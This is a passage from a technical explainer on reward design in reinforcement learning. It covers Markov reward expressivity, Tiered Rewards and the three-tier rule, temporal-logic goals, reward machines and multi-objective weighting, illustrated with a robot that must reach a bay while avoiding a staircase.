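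For the robot, with a and b as the only unknowns, the five ranked pairs give five inequalities. Ranking Long above Wait requires 0.531a ≥ ε, and ranking Wait above Quit requires 0.9b ≥ ε. The other three hold whenever these two do. If neither a nor b may exceed 1, the largest possible margin is 0.531, so the order passes the test. Any positive a and b would pass, although the margin may be smaller.

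For a set of acceptable policies, the program doesn't have to compare each one with every unacceptable policy. It is enough to check the neighbours, meaning unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. With ten states and four actions, each policy has 30 neighbours, compared with about a million policies in total. If the acceptable policies beat all these neighbours, they beat every other unacceptable policy as well, because any path of improvements from outside the set has to enter it through a neighbour. (Abel and colleagues' bound on the number of neighbours leaves out the number of states, but the corrected bound is still polynomial.)

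The running time is polynomial in the length of the task description. With N comparisons, solving the program takes time proportional to about N³. Five comparisons give an answer at once, but ranking all million policies in the ten-state example would take something like 10¹⁸ operations. The polynomial running time also depends on letting the program choose any real numbers as rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that the problem for partial orders becomes NP-hard if every reward has to be 0 or 1.

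Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many passed the test. The standard setting had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies, with 200 random sets for each data point. Some sets failed in nearly every setting. More sets passed under the range version than under the equal version, and fewer passed as the acceptable policies became more numerous or less alike. Random sets are a harsh test, since real designers don't choose policies at random, but the results show that failure isn't confined to contrived examples.

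A second experiment used Russell and Norvig's grid, with a fire instead of lava and a 35% chance of slipping sideways on each move. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. In both, an agent next to the fire steers in a direction that cannot lead into it and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Abel and colleagues ran Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, 50 times for 250 episodes of ten steps each. With the reward from the linear program, it quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a perfect match with the acceptable policies, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

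### Which sets of policies can be optimal

Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for the equal version. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some reward if and only if the designer can describe it by listing the allowed actions in each state separately. A policy then belongs to the set if it uses only allowed actions. The reward that achieves this is simple: 0 for an allowed action and −1 for any other. (This assumes that the agent can reach every state, since the return cannot register what a policy would do in a state it never visits.)

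The condition is restrictive. With four states and three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies and about 2.4 × 10²⁴ non-empty sets of them. If every policy visits every state, only 7⁴ = 2,401 of those sets can be the full set of optimal deterministic policies, because each state has seven non-empty sets of allowed actions. Of the 3,240 sets of two policies, 324 qualify. The condition also rules out any task that requires randomness. No Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would have to be optimal too.

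A single deterministic policy always meets the condition. The weakest demand is therefore trivial to meet in a known environment: the designer can find a deterministic Pareto-optimal policy by some other means and reward the agent for copying it. But this requires the designer to solve the problem that the agent was supposed to solve. The demand only becomes interesting when one reward has to work in environments the designer has not analysed.

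Skalse and Abate also ask when a single reward can replace several, if it has to reproduce a complete ranking of policies. Suppose there are k rewards, with expected returns J₁ to J_k, and some rule that ranks policies by these returns. They prove that if any single Markov reward gives the same ranking, then a weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does so too. Four common rules therefore fail, except in degenerate cases:

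- rank by the most important return and use the next one only to break ties
- rank by the worst of the returns
- count how many returns reach their thresholds
- bring one return up to a threshold, then maximise another

No single reward can rank options by their lowest return. Suppose one action gives returns of (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Each scores 0 under this ranking, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives (0.5, 0.5) on average, which scores 0.5. Under any single reward, the coin toss earns the average of what the two actions earn, so it can never beat both.

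Despite this theorem, a designer who has only a partial order can still guarantee a Pareto-optimal result, because any weighted sum with positive weights respects dominance on the separate returns. However, the designer can no longer settle the remaining trade-offs by some other rule, such as a threshold.

### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis states that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning finite sequences of observations and actions. The first four conditions are von Neumann and Morgenstern's:

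- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing both A and B with the same chance of C does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four guarantee a utility u for each history, and one can always turn it into a reward by paying the agent the change in u at each step. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If the same transition t comes before both A and B, the strength of the preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, which depends only on t. The five axioms hold if and only if the utility has the form

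u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r is a Markov reward and the empty history has utility 0. The ordinary discounted return is the special case in which γ(t) is the same for every transition.

The two-room task violates the fifth axiom. The designer prefers the right door in room 2 if the robot used the left door in room 1, and the left door if it used the right. The axiom allows putting a transition in front to weaken or remove a preference, but not to reverse it.

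The step-by-step order violates completeness, so the theorem doesn't directly supply a reward for it. The designer first has to fill in the missing comparisons so that the order satisfies all five axioms, for example by choosing positive values of a and b. Working with histories has the benefit that Bowling and colleagues' preferences don't depend on the environment, which only determines which lotteries the agent can obtain. A reward that represents such preferences is therefore right whatever the transition probabilities are.

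### From one environment to all of them

Abel and colleagues extend their test to a finite list of environments by putting all the inequalities into one linear program. They also show that a task can be expressible in each of two environments separately but not in both with the same reward. In their example, a start state leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In the first environment, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The acceptable policies take the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2. The agent therefore ends up staying in state 1 in the first environment and in state 2 in the second, so the state that should have the higher reward differs between them.

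This example depends on the reward being a function of the state alone. If the reward can also depend on the action, a reward of 0 for the prescribed actions and −1 for any others works in both environments. Abel and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic in taking the example to mean that the designer must know exactly which environment the agent will inhabit. However, the action-based reward just dictates the policy, and a fixed policy that is Pareto-optimal in one environment may be terrible in another.

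The reach-avoid preference does not have this problem because it describes outcomes rather than listing policies, so the set of Pareto-optimal policies changes with the transition probabilities. If goals and obstacles are absorbing, a policy that dominates another step by step also has the higher value of aX_g − bX_o for any positive a and b. A single reward therefore meets the weakest demand in every such environment. However, as the charge on Short's route showed, no single reward makes all Pareto-optimal policies tie in every such environment.

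For some instructions, no fixed reward works in every environment. Skalse and Abate give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". Whether the agent could return depends on the transition probabilities. In any one environment, a designer could penalise the states from which return is impossible. But those states differ between environments, and Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment. They suggest letting the reward depend on learned estimates of what the agent could achieve from each state, but they only sketch an algorithm for this.

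### Remembering a bad state

In Littman and colleagues' example, bad states are not always absorbing. The agent either passes through a bad state once on its way to the goal or takes a gamble that traps it in one with probability p. The gamble is the right choice. With γ = 0.8 and +1 for the goal, a penalty for bad states could make the agent choose it at p = 0.1 but not at p = 0.3. Above p = 0.2, the gamble has the larger expected penalty because its expected discounted number of steps in a bad state, 5p, exceeds the other route's 1.

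The designer wants to know whether the agent has ever been in a bad state, but a Markov reward can only penalize each visit. The designer can fix this by adding a one-bit flag to the state, which starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 when the agent enters a bad state. The reward can then depend on the flag.

How the reward depends on the flag matters. Suppose the reward subtracts r for the first bad step only but still rewards reaching the goal afterwards. The safe-looking route through the bad state yields 0.8 − r, and the gamble yields 0.8(1 − p) − rp, so the agent correctly chooses the gamble only if r > 0.8p/(1 − p). The required penalty is 0.09 at p = 0.1, 0.34 at p = 0.3 and 7.2 at p = 0.9. For every p below 1, some penalty now works, but the designer still has to know p to choose it.

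If the goal also gives no reward once the flag is 1, the first route earns −r. The gamble is then better by (0.8 + r)(1 − p), which is positive for every p below 1, even with no penalty. For scoring purposes, the first visit to a bad state is now as final as falling down the stairs, so the example becomes an ordinary reach-avoid task with absorbing obstacles.

Toro Icarte and colleagues developed a general version of this repair called a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the run, moves between a finite number of internal states when certain events occur, and sets the reward according to its current state. The agent's state becomes the pair of environment state and machine state, so the reward is Markov again. A machine for the bad-state example needs two internal states. For the two-room task, the machine can store the last door used and give a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses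 the opposite one next. The drawback of adding memory is that the agent has more states to learn about. Ten separate yes-or-no flags, for example, can multiply the number of states by 1,024.

Littman and colleagues generate the memory automatically from a logical formula. Their language, geometric linear temporal logic or GLTL, differs from ordinary linear temporal logic in that each operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step. The task in their example is "avoid bad states until reaching the goal". The translation turns it into a small machine that accepts when the agent reaches the goal and rejects when the agent enters a bad state or time runs out. (The paper names the wrong action as the result at one point, but its definitions favour the gamble.)

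The chance of expiry works like a discount factor, so GLTL doesn't maximise the plain probability of success. If the formula has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, it ranks the robot's five behaviours by X_g alone. It therefore prefers Short to Long, though Long always succeeds and Short falls down the stairs one time in ten. It also gives Wait and Quit the same score, because never arriving and falling both count as failure. The formula is the same in every environment, but it ties some pairs that the step-by-step order ranks.

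### Temporal-logic goals

Goals in ordinary linear temporal logic don't expire. An agent with the goal "eventually reach the bay" should maximise the probability of ever arriving, however long it takes. A discounted reward with a fixed γ can't capture this in every environment, because a reliable route, if long enough, will score lower than a faster but less reliable one. At γ = 0.99, a 90% chance of arriving at step 3 scores higher than certain arrival at step 14. Raising γ to 0.999 only lengthens the detour needed, so that the 90% chance scores higher than certain arrival at step 109.

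Researchers have tried many translations from temporal logic to rewards. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first translation for agents that learn without a model of the environment, in 2014. In 2019, Hahn and colleagues found counterexamples to it and repaired it with a different kind of automaton. These methods have extra parameters, and the optimal policy for the reward becomes optimal for the formula only in a limit the parameters never reach.

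*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a translation that preserves optimal policies by using one of two discount factors depending on the state. It leaves open whether any translation, to either discounted reward or long-run average reward per step, can preserve them without depending on the transition probabilities. Le and colleagues have since given a translation to average reward that preserves optimal policies.

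Average reward suits these goals because it ignores any finite delay. If reaching the goal yields a reward of 1 at every step afterwards, a policy's average reward equals its probability of ever arriving. For the robot, that makes Long optimal, as the formula requires. But a policy that reaches the bay just as reliably after a million steps has the same average, so an optimal policy may be one that Long dominates. Average reward is therefore the wrong objective for a designer who cares about speed as well as reliability.

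A correct translation doesn't guarantee that the agent can learn the policy either. An algorithm meets the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) standard if, after a limited number of samples, it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an algorithm can meet this standard for a temporal-logic formula if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula. "Reach the bay within 20 steps without falling" meets this condition, but "eventually reach the bay" and "never fall" do not.

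The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in a state where either action nearly always leaves it in place. With a tiny probability p, one action leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the environments differ only in which action does which. Repeating the right action eventually reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one never does. If p is one in a million, an agent that tries 10,000 steps has about a 1% chance of leaving the starting state. If it doesn't leave, it has to guess which action is right. As with the instruction "stay in the good state for ever", no fixed number of steps is enough for every p.

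Discounting avoids the problem by reducing the loss from a wrong choice. With γ = 0.9 and the same p, the right action has a discounted goal arrival of only about 0.000009, so choosing the wrong one loses almost nothing. The discounted task is therefore learnable to within a small error, but only because success in the distant future counts for almost nothing in the reward.

Recent work often combines a logical formula with a hard safety constraint. In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) split a formula into a sequence of small reach-avoid tasks and train one policy to carry them out in order. They argue that a bonus for success and a penalty for failure do not achieve safety, especially when safety conflicts with progress. So they require the agent to avoid forbidden states whenever it can, and to maximise the reward subject to that constraint. In their navigation experiments,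 their method did substantially better than earlier ones on formulas the agent had not seen in training.

Guo and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the guarantee for reach-avoid rewards, because they require more than Pareto optimality. Short is Pareto-optimal, and it is the best behaviour when the goal has a reward of 1 and the staircase has a reward of −1, but the robot falls 10% of the time. Under a hard constraint, the robot would have to choose Long, because Long reaches the bay without risk of falling.

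## Setting the rewards for goals, obstacles and all other states

If background steps carry no reward, any positive reward for the goal and any penalty for the obstacle will stop a dominated policy from being optimal. But designers often add a small penalty for every step to discourage delay. Once the background reward is not zero, the three rewards have to be chosen together, because making the obstacle's the lowest and the goal's the highest is not enough to rule out dominated policies.

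### The three-tier rule

Zhou and colleagues sort the states into three tiers and give every state in a tier the same reward. Obstacles give r_obs, background states give r_bg and goals give r_goal. Goals and obstacles are absorbing, and the agent receives their reward once, on arrival. A reward of this form is a Tiered Reward if

r_obs < r_bg/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term, the waiting value W, is the return of an agent that stays in the background for ever. Under the rule, reaching a goal must be worth more than W, and hitting an obstacle must be worth less.

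W can be much larger than the background reward r_bg. At γ = 0.9, it is ten times as large, so if the obstacle gives −1 and the goal gives +1, r_bg has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. At γ = 0.99, r_bg has to lie between −0.01 and 0.01.

If the background reward is too high, the agent avoids the goal. Suppose the designer gives the robot 0.2 for every step it spends upright on the floor, −1 for the staircase and +1 for the bay. Standing still forever returns 2, while Long returns only 1.469 because reaching the bay ends the run and stops the rewards. If the background reward is far too low, Quit becomes optimal.

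### Why the rule works

A run that reaches a goal at step t collects the background reward at steps 0 to t − 1 and then the goal's reward. The background steps add up to W(1 − γ^t), so the return is

W(1 − γ^t) + γ^t r_goal = W + γ^t(r_goal − W).

By the same calculation, a run that hits an obstacle at step t returns W − γ^t(W − r_obs). A run that does neither returns W. Now let

a = r_goal − W and b = W − r_obs.

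Averaging over all the runs that a policy can produce gives its expected return:

V = W + aX_g − bX_o.

W is the same for every policy, so only a and b affect the ranking. The three-tier rule is the requirement that both are positive.

If one policy dominates another step by step, it is at least as good on both X_g and X_o and better on at least one. Because a and b are positive, its return is strictly higher, so no policy can dominate an optimal one.

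This argument does not involve the transition probabilities. They determine which pairs of X_g and X_o the agent can achieve, but not how the return depends on X_g and X_o. The same three rewards therefore work on a dry floor, on a wet floor or in a different building.

The argument also covers policies that use randomness or memory. For example, a robot might toss a coin to choose between Short and Long, or turn back after its second slip but not its first. Each such policy still gives a probability of first arrival at each step, and the formula for V uses nothing else about the policy. In a finite MDP, some policy without randomness or memory achieves the highest return of any policy, so no policy can dominate it, even one that uses randomness or memory.

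Tiered Rewards also fill a gap in Zhou and colleagues' argument that an undominated policy always exists. They argue this from there being finitely many policies, but that number is finite only if policies never randomise. With randomisation there are infinitely many, and a search that keeps moving to a better policy might never stop. However, a finite MDP has an optimal policy for any Tiered Reward, and that policy is undominated, so an undominated policy exists even when policies can randomise.

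### The effect of a step penalty

By the formula, a penalty of c per step lowers W by c/(1 − γ), which raises a and lowers b by that amount. If the designer starts with −1 for the staircase, 0 for the floor and +1 for the bay, a and b are both 1. Adding a penalty of 0.1 per step at γ = 0.9 raises a to 2 and lowers b to 0, so the step penalty cancels the penalty for falling down the stairs.

The designer can restore the original balance by choosing a and b first and then setting r_goal = W + a and r_obs = W − b. With a step penalty of 0.1 and a = b = 1, this gives 0 for the bay and −2 for the staircase. Every behaviour's return is then exactly 1 lower than it was with rewards of −1, 0 and +1, so the ranking is the same. Once a and b are fixed, the step penalty doesn't make the optimal policy any faster. Discounting already makes early arrival more valuable. (A penalty can still affect how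 quickly the agent learns, which matters more once there are subgoals.)

Adding the same constant to all three rewards can also change the ranking. At γ = 0.9, raising every reward by 0.1 raises W by 1, so a falls by 0.9 and b rises by 0.9. Multiplying all three rewards by a positive constant doesn't change the ranking, because it scales a and b by the same factor.

### The published proof

Zhou and colleagues prove their theorem by contradiction. They show that if some policy π dominated the optimal policy π*, π would have the higher return, which is impossible.

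In the notation above, a run that reaches a goal at step t has return u_t = W + aγ^t, and a run that hits an obstacle at step t has return v_t = W − bγ^t. The first step of the proof is to show that u_t falls and v_t rises as t grows, so a later goal is worse and a later obstacle is better. Both follow from the three-tier rule, which makes the differences u_t − u_{t+1} = γ^t(1 − γ)a and v_{t+1} − v_t = γ^t(1 − γ)b positive.

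The proof then writes the value of a policy as

V = sum over t of (g_t u_t + o_t v_t).

This leaves out runs that never end. If a policy has probability n of staying in the background for ever, its value should include another term, nW. The omission is surprising because *Specifying Behavior Preference with Tiered Reward Functions* (Zhou, Sowerby and Littman, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, explicitly ranks staying in the background for ever between reaching a goal and hitting an obstacle.

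Next, the proof rearranges the difference in value between π and π*. For the goals, it replaces

sum over t of (g_t − g*_t)u_t

with

sum over t of (G(t) − G*(t))(u_t − u_{t+1}).

The purpose is to bring in the running totals, because dominance is a statement about them. This step leaves something out as well. If we add up only the terms as far as step N, the rearrangement produces an extra term, (G(N) − G*(N))u_N. As N grows, u_N approaches W rather than zero. The extra term therefore approaches W times the difference between the two policies' chances of ever reaching a goal. The obstacles produce a matching term, W times the difference in their chances of ever hitting an obstacle. (The appendix loses these terms by splitting one infinite sum into two sums that may each diverge.)

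The two omissions cancel exactly. Every run reaches a goal, hits an obstacle or never ends, so the three probabilities add up to 1. If π ends its runs 10 percentage points more often than π*, it has 10 points fewer runs that never end. The lost boundary terms come to +0.1W and the omitted runs to −0.1W. The final expression is therefore correct:

V − V* = sum over t of (1 − γ)γ^t [a(G(t) − G*(t)) − b(O(t) − O*(t))].

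This equals a times the difference in X_g minus b times the difference in X_o, as in the shorter derivation.

The robot example shows why the cancellation matters. Suppose the rewards are −2 for the staircase, −0.1 for the floor and 0.5 for the bay, which satisfy the rule because W = −1. Long returns −0.203. The proof's value formula gives Wait a value of 0 because Wait never reaches the bay or the staircase, so Wait would seem better than Long even though Long dominates it. Wait's actual return is −1, so Long is better by 0.797, which is also the difference given by the proof's last line. The proof's conclusion therefore holds, but a program that uses the value formula will compute wrong values for policies that may never finish.

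### Why no weaker rule works everywhere

Zhou and colleagues present the rule as a sufficient condition. Two very small environments show that it is also necessary for a reward of this form to guarantee Pareto-optimal behaviour in every environment.

In the first environment, the agent starts in a background state and can either wait there forever or go to a goal at step 1. Going to the goal dominates waiting. Waiting returns W and going returns W + γa, so if a is negative, the optimal policy is to wait, which is dominated.

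The second environment is the same except that the second action leads to an obstacle. Waiting now dominates. The return is W for waiting and W − γb for hitting the obstacle, so if b is negative, the agent goes straight to the obstacle.

A designer who wants every optimal policy to be undominated needs strict inequalities. If a is 0, waiting and going to the goal tie in the first environment, and if b is 0, waiting and hitting the obstacle tie in the second. The agent might still choose correctly, but its choice then depends on an arbitrary detail, such as which action the program lists first.

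In any one environment, though, a reward can break the rule without doing visible harm. Suppose the staircase gives −1 and the bay gives +1, and the designer gradually increases the penalty for each step on the floor. At γ = 0.9, b reaches zero when the penalty is 0.1, but Short remains the best of the robot's five behaviours until the penalty reaches about 0.87, when Quit overtakes it. For any penalty between those two figures, the robot behaves acceptably in every test on this floor. But if someone then blocks the way to the bay, leaving only Wait and Quit, the robot chooses Quit and goes down the stairs.

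### Three rewards on the robot and on a grid

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the danger with three reward functions that all have the intuitive order r_obs < r_bg < r_goal. The first is −1 for the obstacle, −0.1 for the background and +1 for the goal. The second is −1, 0 and 0.5, and the third is −1, −0.9 and 0. Here are the robot's returns under each, with γ = 0.9.

| | −1, −0.1, 1 | −1, 0, 0.5 | −1, −0.9, 0 |
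|---|---|---|---|
| W | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| a | 2 | 0.5 | 9 |
| b | 0 | 1 | −8 |
| Short | 0.312 | 0.255 | −2.512 |
| Middle | 0.122 | 0.251 | −3.715 |
| Long | 0.063 | 0.266 | −4.217 |
| Quit | −1 | −0.9 | −1.8 |
| Wait | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Optimal | Short | Long | Quit |

The reward with a background of −0.1 leads to a sensible behaviour, but it is exactly on the boundary. Because b is zero, the return is −1 + 2X_g, and the chance of falling matters only because a fallen robot never reaches the bay. Wait and Quit therefore tie at −1. A designer could easily look at Short's success and mistakenly conclude that the robot avoided the stairs because of the −1.

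The reward with a background of 0 satisfies the rule, with b twice as large as a. Long is optimal, though it beats Short by only 0.011. Under the reward with a background of −0.9, each step on the floor is penalised nearly as much as a fall, so falling at once gives the smallest total penalty. Since b is −8, hitting the staircase increases the return compared with waiting, and hitting it sooner increases the return more.

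These rewards were first tested on Russell and Norvig's lava grid. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, and γ is again 0.9. On this grid, the optimal policies for the rewards with backgrounds of −0.1 and 0 are both Pareto-optimal, and both dominate the optimal policy for the reward with a background of −0.9.

The values of a and b suggest that the bad reward fails because it encourages the agent to end the run, whether at the goal or in the lava. At 9, a is far larger than under the other two rewards, so the agent has a strong incentive to reach the goal rather than stay in the background, but it also has an incentive of 8 to reach the lava. Zhou and colleagues give a different explanation, which is roughly that the bad reward neither encourages reaching the goal nor does much to keep the agent out of the lava.

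The paper's example of a good reward, with values of −1, −0.1 and +1, produces an undominated policy on the grid, but it isn't a Tiered Reward because the rule would require −1 to be strictly less than −1. The reward works on this grid and for the robot, but it isn't guaranteed to work in every environment.

To find out how often the intuitive order fails, Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards that satisfied it and computed an optimal policy for each on the grid. Of these policies, 90.5% were dominated, even though many designers would accept any of those rewards at a glance.

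The exact percentage matters less than the pattern, because it depends on the discount factor and on how the random numbers are drawn. The accompanying scatter plot shows only each policy's probability of ever reaching the goal and of ever reaching the lava. If the count also used only those two probabilities, it would treat some fast policies as dominated that are not dominated under the step-by-step order. For instance, Long beats Short if only the eventual probabilities are compared. The plot's caption describes the result as a share of all policies, but the sample contains only policies that are optimal for some reward of the intuitive form.

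A short calculation shows how few rewards satisfy the three-tier rule. Suppose a designer picks three numbers at random between −1 and 1 and assigns the lowest to obstacles, the middle one to the background and the highest to goals. About 8% of such rewards satisfy the rule at γ = 0.9, and fewer than 1% do at γ = 0.99. Some of the others are harmless on some grids, but none guarantees Pareto-optimal behaviour.

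Professional researchers get rewards wrong as well. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving (Abstract Reprint)*, Knox describes a survey that applied eight simple sanity checks to the reward functions in published work on learning to drive, wherever the publication gave enough information, and found near-universal flaws. Not all of these flaws violate the three-tier rule, because driving involves more than reaching goals and avoiding obstacles, but they show that a reward can look reasonable to its designers and reviewers and still be faulty.

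### One payment or a payment at every step

Everything so far assumes that a goal or obstacle gives its reward once. If it pays at every step for ever instead, arriving at a goal is worth r_goal/(1 − γ), and the same applies to obstacles. The two weights become

a = (r_goal − r_bg)/(1 − γ) and b = (r_bg − r_obs)/(1 − γ).

Both are positive exactly when

r_obs < r_bg < r_goal.

The intuitive order is the correct rule provided that the rewards never stop. It fails when the agent is rewarded only once for arriving, because an agent that waits is rewarded forever.

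The choice between single and continuing rewards can completely change the optimal behaviour. With rewards of −1, −0.9 and 0, single rewards make a = 9 and b = −8, and it is optimal for the robot to throw itself down the stairs. With continuing rewards, a is still 9 but b is 1. Short becomes optimal with a return of −3.168, and Quit comes last with −9.9, because a fallen robot keeps losing 1 at every step. With rewards of −1, −0.1 and +1, switching from single to continuing rewards raises b from 0 to 9 and breaks the tie between Wait and Quit.

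If the agent kept receiving reward after reaching a goal or an obstacle, none of the 1,000 rewards behind the 90.5% figure would have had a dominated optimal policy, since all of them had the intuitive order. The experiment measures how often that order fails when runs end on arrival. Most designers still face that case, because training software usually ends a run once the agent reaches a goal or an obstacle.

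A paper's definitions don't always make clear whether an absorbing state gives its reward once or at every step. Zhou and colleagues define the reward as a function of the state, make goals and obstacles absorbing, and have the agent maximise the discounted sum over all steps. Taken literally, these definitions mean that an absorbing state gives its reward at every step, but the proof counts it only once. Their theorem holds on either reading, because their definition of a tiered environment separately requires r_obs < r_bg < r_goal. Without that requirement, the convention would matter. For example, at γ = 0.9, rewards of −2 for obstacles, −0.1 for the background and −0.5 for goals satisfy the three-tier inequality with W = −1, and they work if absorbing states give their reward once. If they give it at every step, the agent does better by staying in the background at −0.1 per step than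 by reaching the goal and getting −0.5 per step.

A designer who isn't sure which convention the software uses can set the background reward to zero. W is then zero under both conventions and at every discount factor, and the rule reduces to a penalty for obstacles and a positive reward for goals. Continuing rewards multiply a and b by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies also stays the same.

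Programs also differ in whether they apply the step penalty to the move that ends the run. Suppose a program subtracts 0.1 for every move, including the last, and adds −1 if the last move ends on the staircase or +1 if it ends at the bay. The reward on arrival is then −1.1 for the staircase and 0.9 for the bay. With W at −1, b is 0.1 instead of 0. A reward that is on the boundary in one program can therefore narrowly satisfy the rule in another.

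### Conditions for the guarantee

The designer has to label the states correctly, because a valid Tiered Reward can otherwise define the wrong task. Suppose the robot's program labels a spot just outside the bay as the bay, and the robot can reach that spot safely at step 2. Under the reward of −1, 0 and 0.5, stopping there returns 0.405, compared with 0.266 for Long. But the robot never enters the real bay, so its record of real arrivals is the same as Wait's, and Long dominates stopping there.

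All states in a tier must also give the same reward. If one background state gives a lower reward than another, the rewards from background steps no longer add up to W(1 − γ^t), and the return depends on the route as well as on the arrival times. An extra penalty on a state that only the best route crosses can then make a dominated policy optimal.

Goals and obstacles have to be absorbing. Zhou and colleagues describe a ten-by-ten "puddle world" in which the agent should reach a goal without stepping in a puddle, but puddles don't stop it. They cite Littman's result that no reward based only on the state makes the agent walk all the way round on dry land when moves succeed with a probability below 0.87. With a penalty of 1 per step, no reward at the goal and a penalty of 70 for a puddle, the agent stays in a corner. If the puddle penalty is 35, it crosses the first strip of puddles and then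 keeps to dry land, and if the penalty is 0, it walks straight through.

Zhou and colleagues use this example to argue that Pareto-optimal policies exist, and that a reward can express them, even when no reward produces the behaviour the designer wanted. But their theorem assumes absorbing obstacles, and the puddles aren't absorbing. The theorem would apply if a flag stopped the scoring at the first puddle, like the one for Littman and colleagues' bad states. Even then, it would guarantee only an undominated policy, which might not be the one that goes all the way round.

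The γ in the rule has to be the one the agent uses. Rewards of −2, −0.1 and +1 satisfy the rule at γ = 0.9, where W is −1, but not at γ = 0.95, where W is −2 and b is zero. Raising γ to 0.99 so that the robot plans further ahead lowers W to −10 and b to −8. The designer would then have to recalculate the rewards, even though the task hasn't changed. Any fixed step penalty violates the rule if γ is close enough to 1, which is another reason to prefer a background reward of zero.

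The theorem is about a policy with exactly the highest expected return, but training usually produces a policy whose return is lower by some amount ε. Another policy may dominate this one, but its return can be at most ε higher. Since a dominating policy is no worse on either total, the formula for V implies that its X_g is at most ε/a higher and its X_o at most ε/b lower.

These limits are useful only if a and b are not tiny. Take rewards of −1.01, −0.1 and +1, which satisfy the rule at γ = 0.9 with b = 0.01. If the way to the bay is blocked, Wait returns −1 and Quit returns −1.009, so a training error of 0.01 is enough to hide the difference between standing still and falling down the stairs. With rewards of −1, 0 and +1, the difference is 0.9. A designer should therefore stay well inside the inequalities. (Mistakes in the code can also break the guarantee, so the designer has to check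 the trained policy as well as the numbers.)

### What the designer still has to know

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a designer must know the particular environment to divide its states into tiers. For the robot, the designer must know where the bay and the staircase are, that a fall ends the run, and that nothing else matters. If the robot might scratch a parked car on the way, the designer has to decide whether to treat a scratch as an obstacle or as part of the background.

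The designer doesn't need to know how long each route takes or how likely it is to end in a fall. They also don't need to list the available policies or work out which are undominated.

But the designer can't tell from the three numbers alone which undominated policy the agent will choose. Under the reward of −1, 0 and 0.5, the robot prefers Long to Short by 0.011. If better grip reduced Short's risk of a fall from 10% to 9%, the same rewards would give Short a return of 0.266, putting it ahead of Long by less than 0.001. Neither choice is dominated. The robot's choice depends on both the ratio b/a and the probabilities in the environment.

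## Choosing weights when objectives conflict

The three-tier rule requires a and b to be positive but does not fix their ratio, and b/a determines which undominated policy the agent chooses. At γ = 0.9, Short and Long tie at b/a = 1.71, and the agent prefers Long at any higher ratio. Suppose the bay gives 0 and each step on the floor gives −0.1. Then W is −1 and a is 1, and the robot takes the long way round only if the staircase gives less than −2.71. Staircase rewards of −2.70 and −2.72 both satisfy the rule, but at −2.70 the robot walks along the top of the stairs and falls in one run out of ten, while at −2.72 it never falls.

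Engineers usually find such numbers by guessing a reward, training the agent, looking at the result and adjusting. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, object that the engineer sees only the policies these guesses happen to produce, and may stop at an acceptable one that is far from the best available. The guesses can also be uninformative. For the robot, lowering the staircase's reward from −1.1 to −2.7 changes nothing, and then a change of 0.02 switches the route. The process also makes the engineer decide trade-offs that someone else should decide, such as how much flood risk a town should accept in return for irrigation.

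### Rewards and values as vectors

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the objectives separate until someone decides how to combine them. Its basic model, the multi-objective Markov decision process, is an ordinary MDP except that each reward is a list of d numbers, one for each objective. A policy's value is also a list, V = (V₁, …, V_d), where Vᵢ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards for objective i.

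The robot's reward is (1, 0) at the bay, (0, −1) at the staircase and (0, 0) on the floor. A policy's value is then (X_g, −X_o). For Short, this is (0.656, −0.073).

Keeping a separate value for each objective also makes behaviour easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that has broken a vase. With a single value, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate values, the owner can see that swerving would have almost removed the risk to the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then decide whether the robot misjudged the risk or its designer put too much weight on the dog.

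A scalarisation, or utility function, turns the list into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + … + w_dV_d. With weights a and b, the robot's weighted sum is aX_g − bX_o, so a three-tier reward is a weighted sum of two objectives.

When the weights aren't known yet, a program can compute a set of policies to choose from. The Pareto set contains every Pareto-optimal policy, and the Pareto front is the set of their value vectors. A convex coverage set contains at least one optimal policy for every choice of weights. For the robot at γ = 0.9, the Pareto set is Short, Middle and Long, but Short and Long alone form a convex coverage set.

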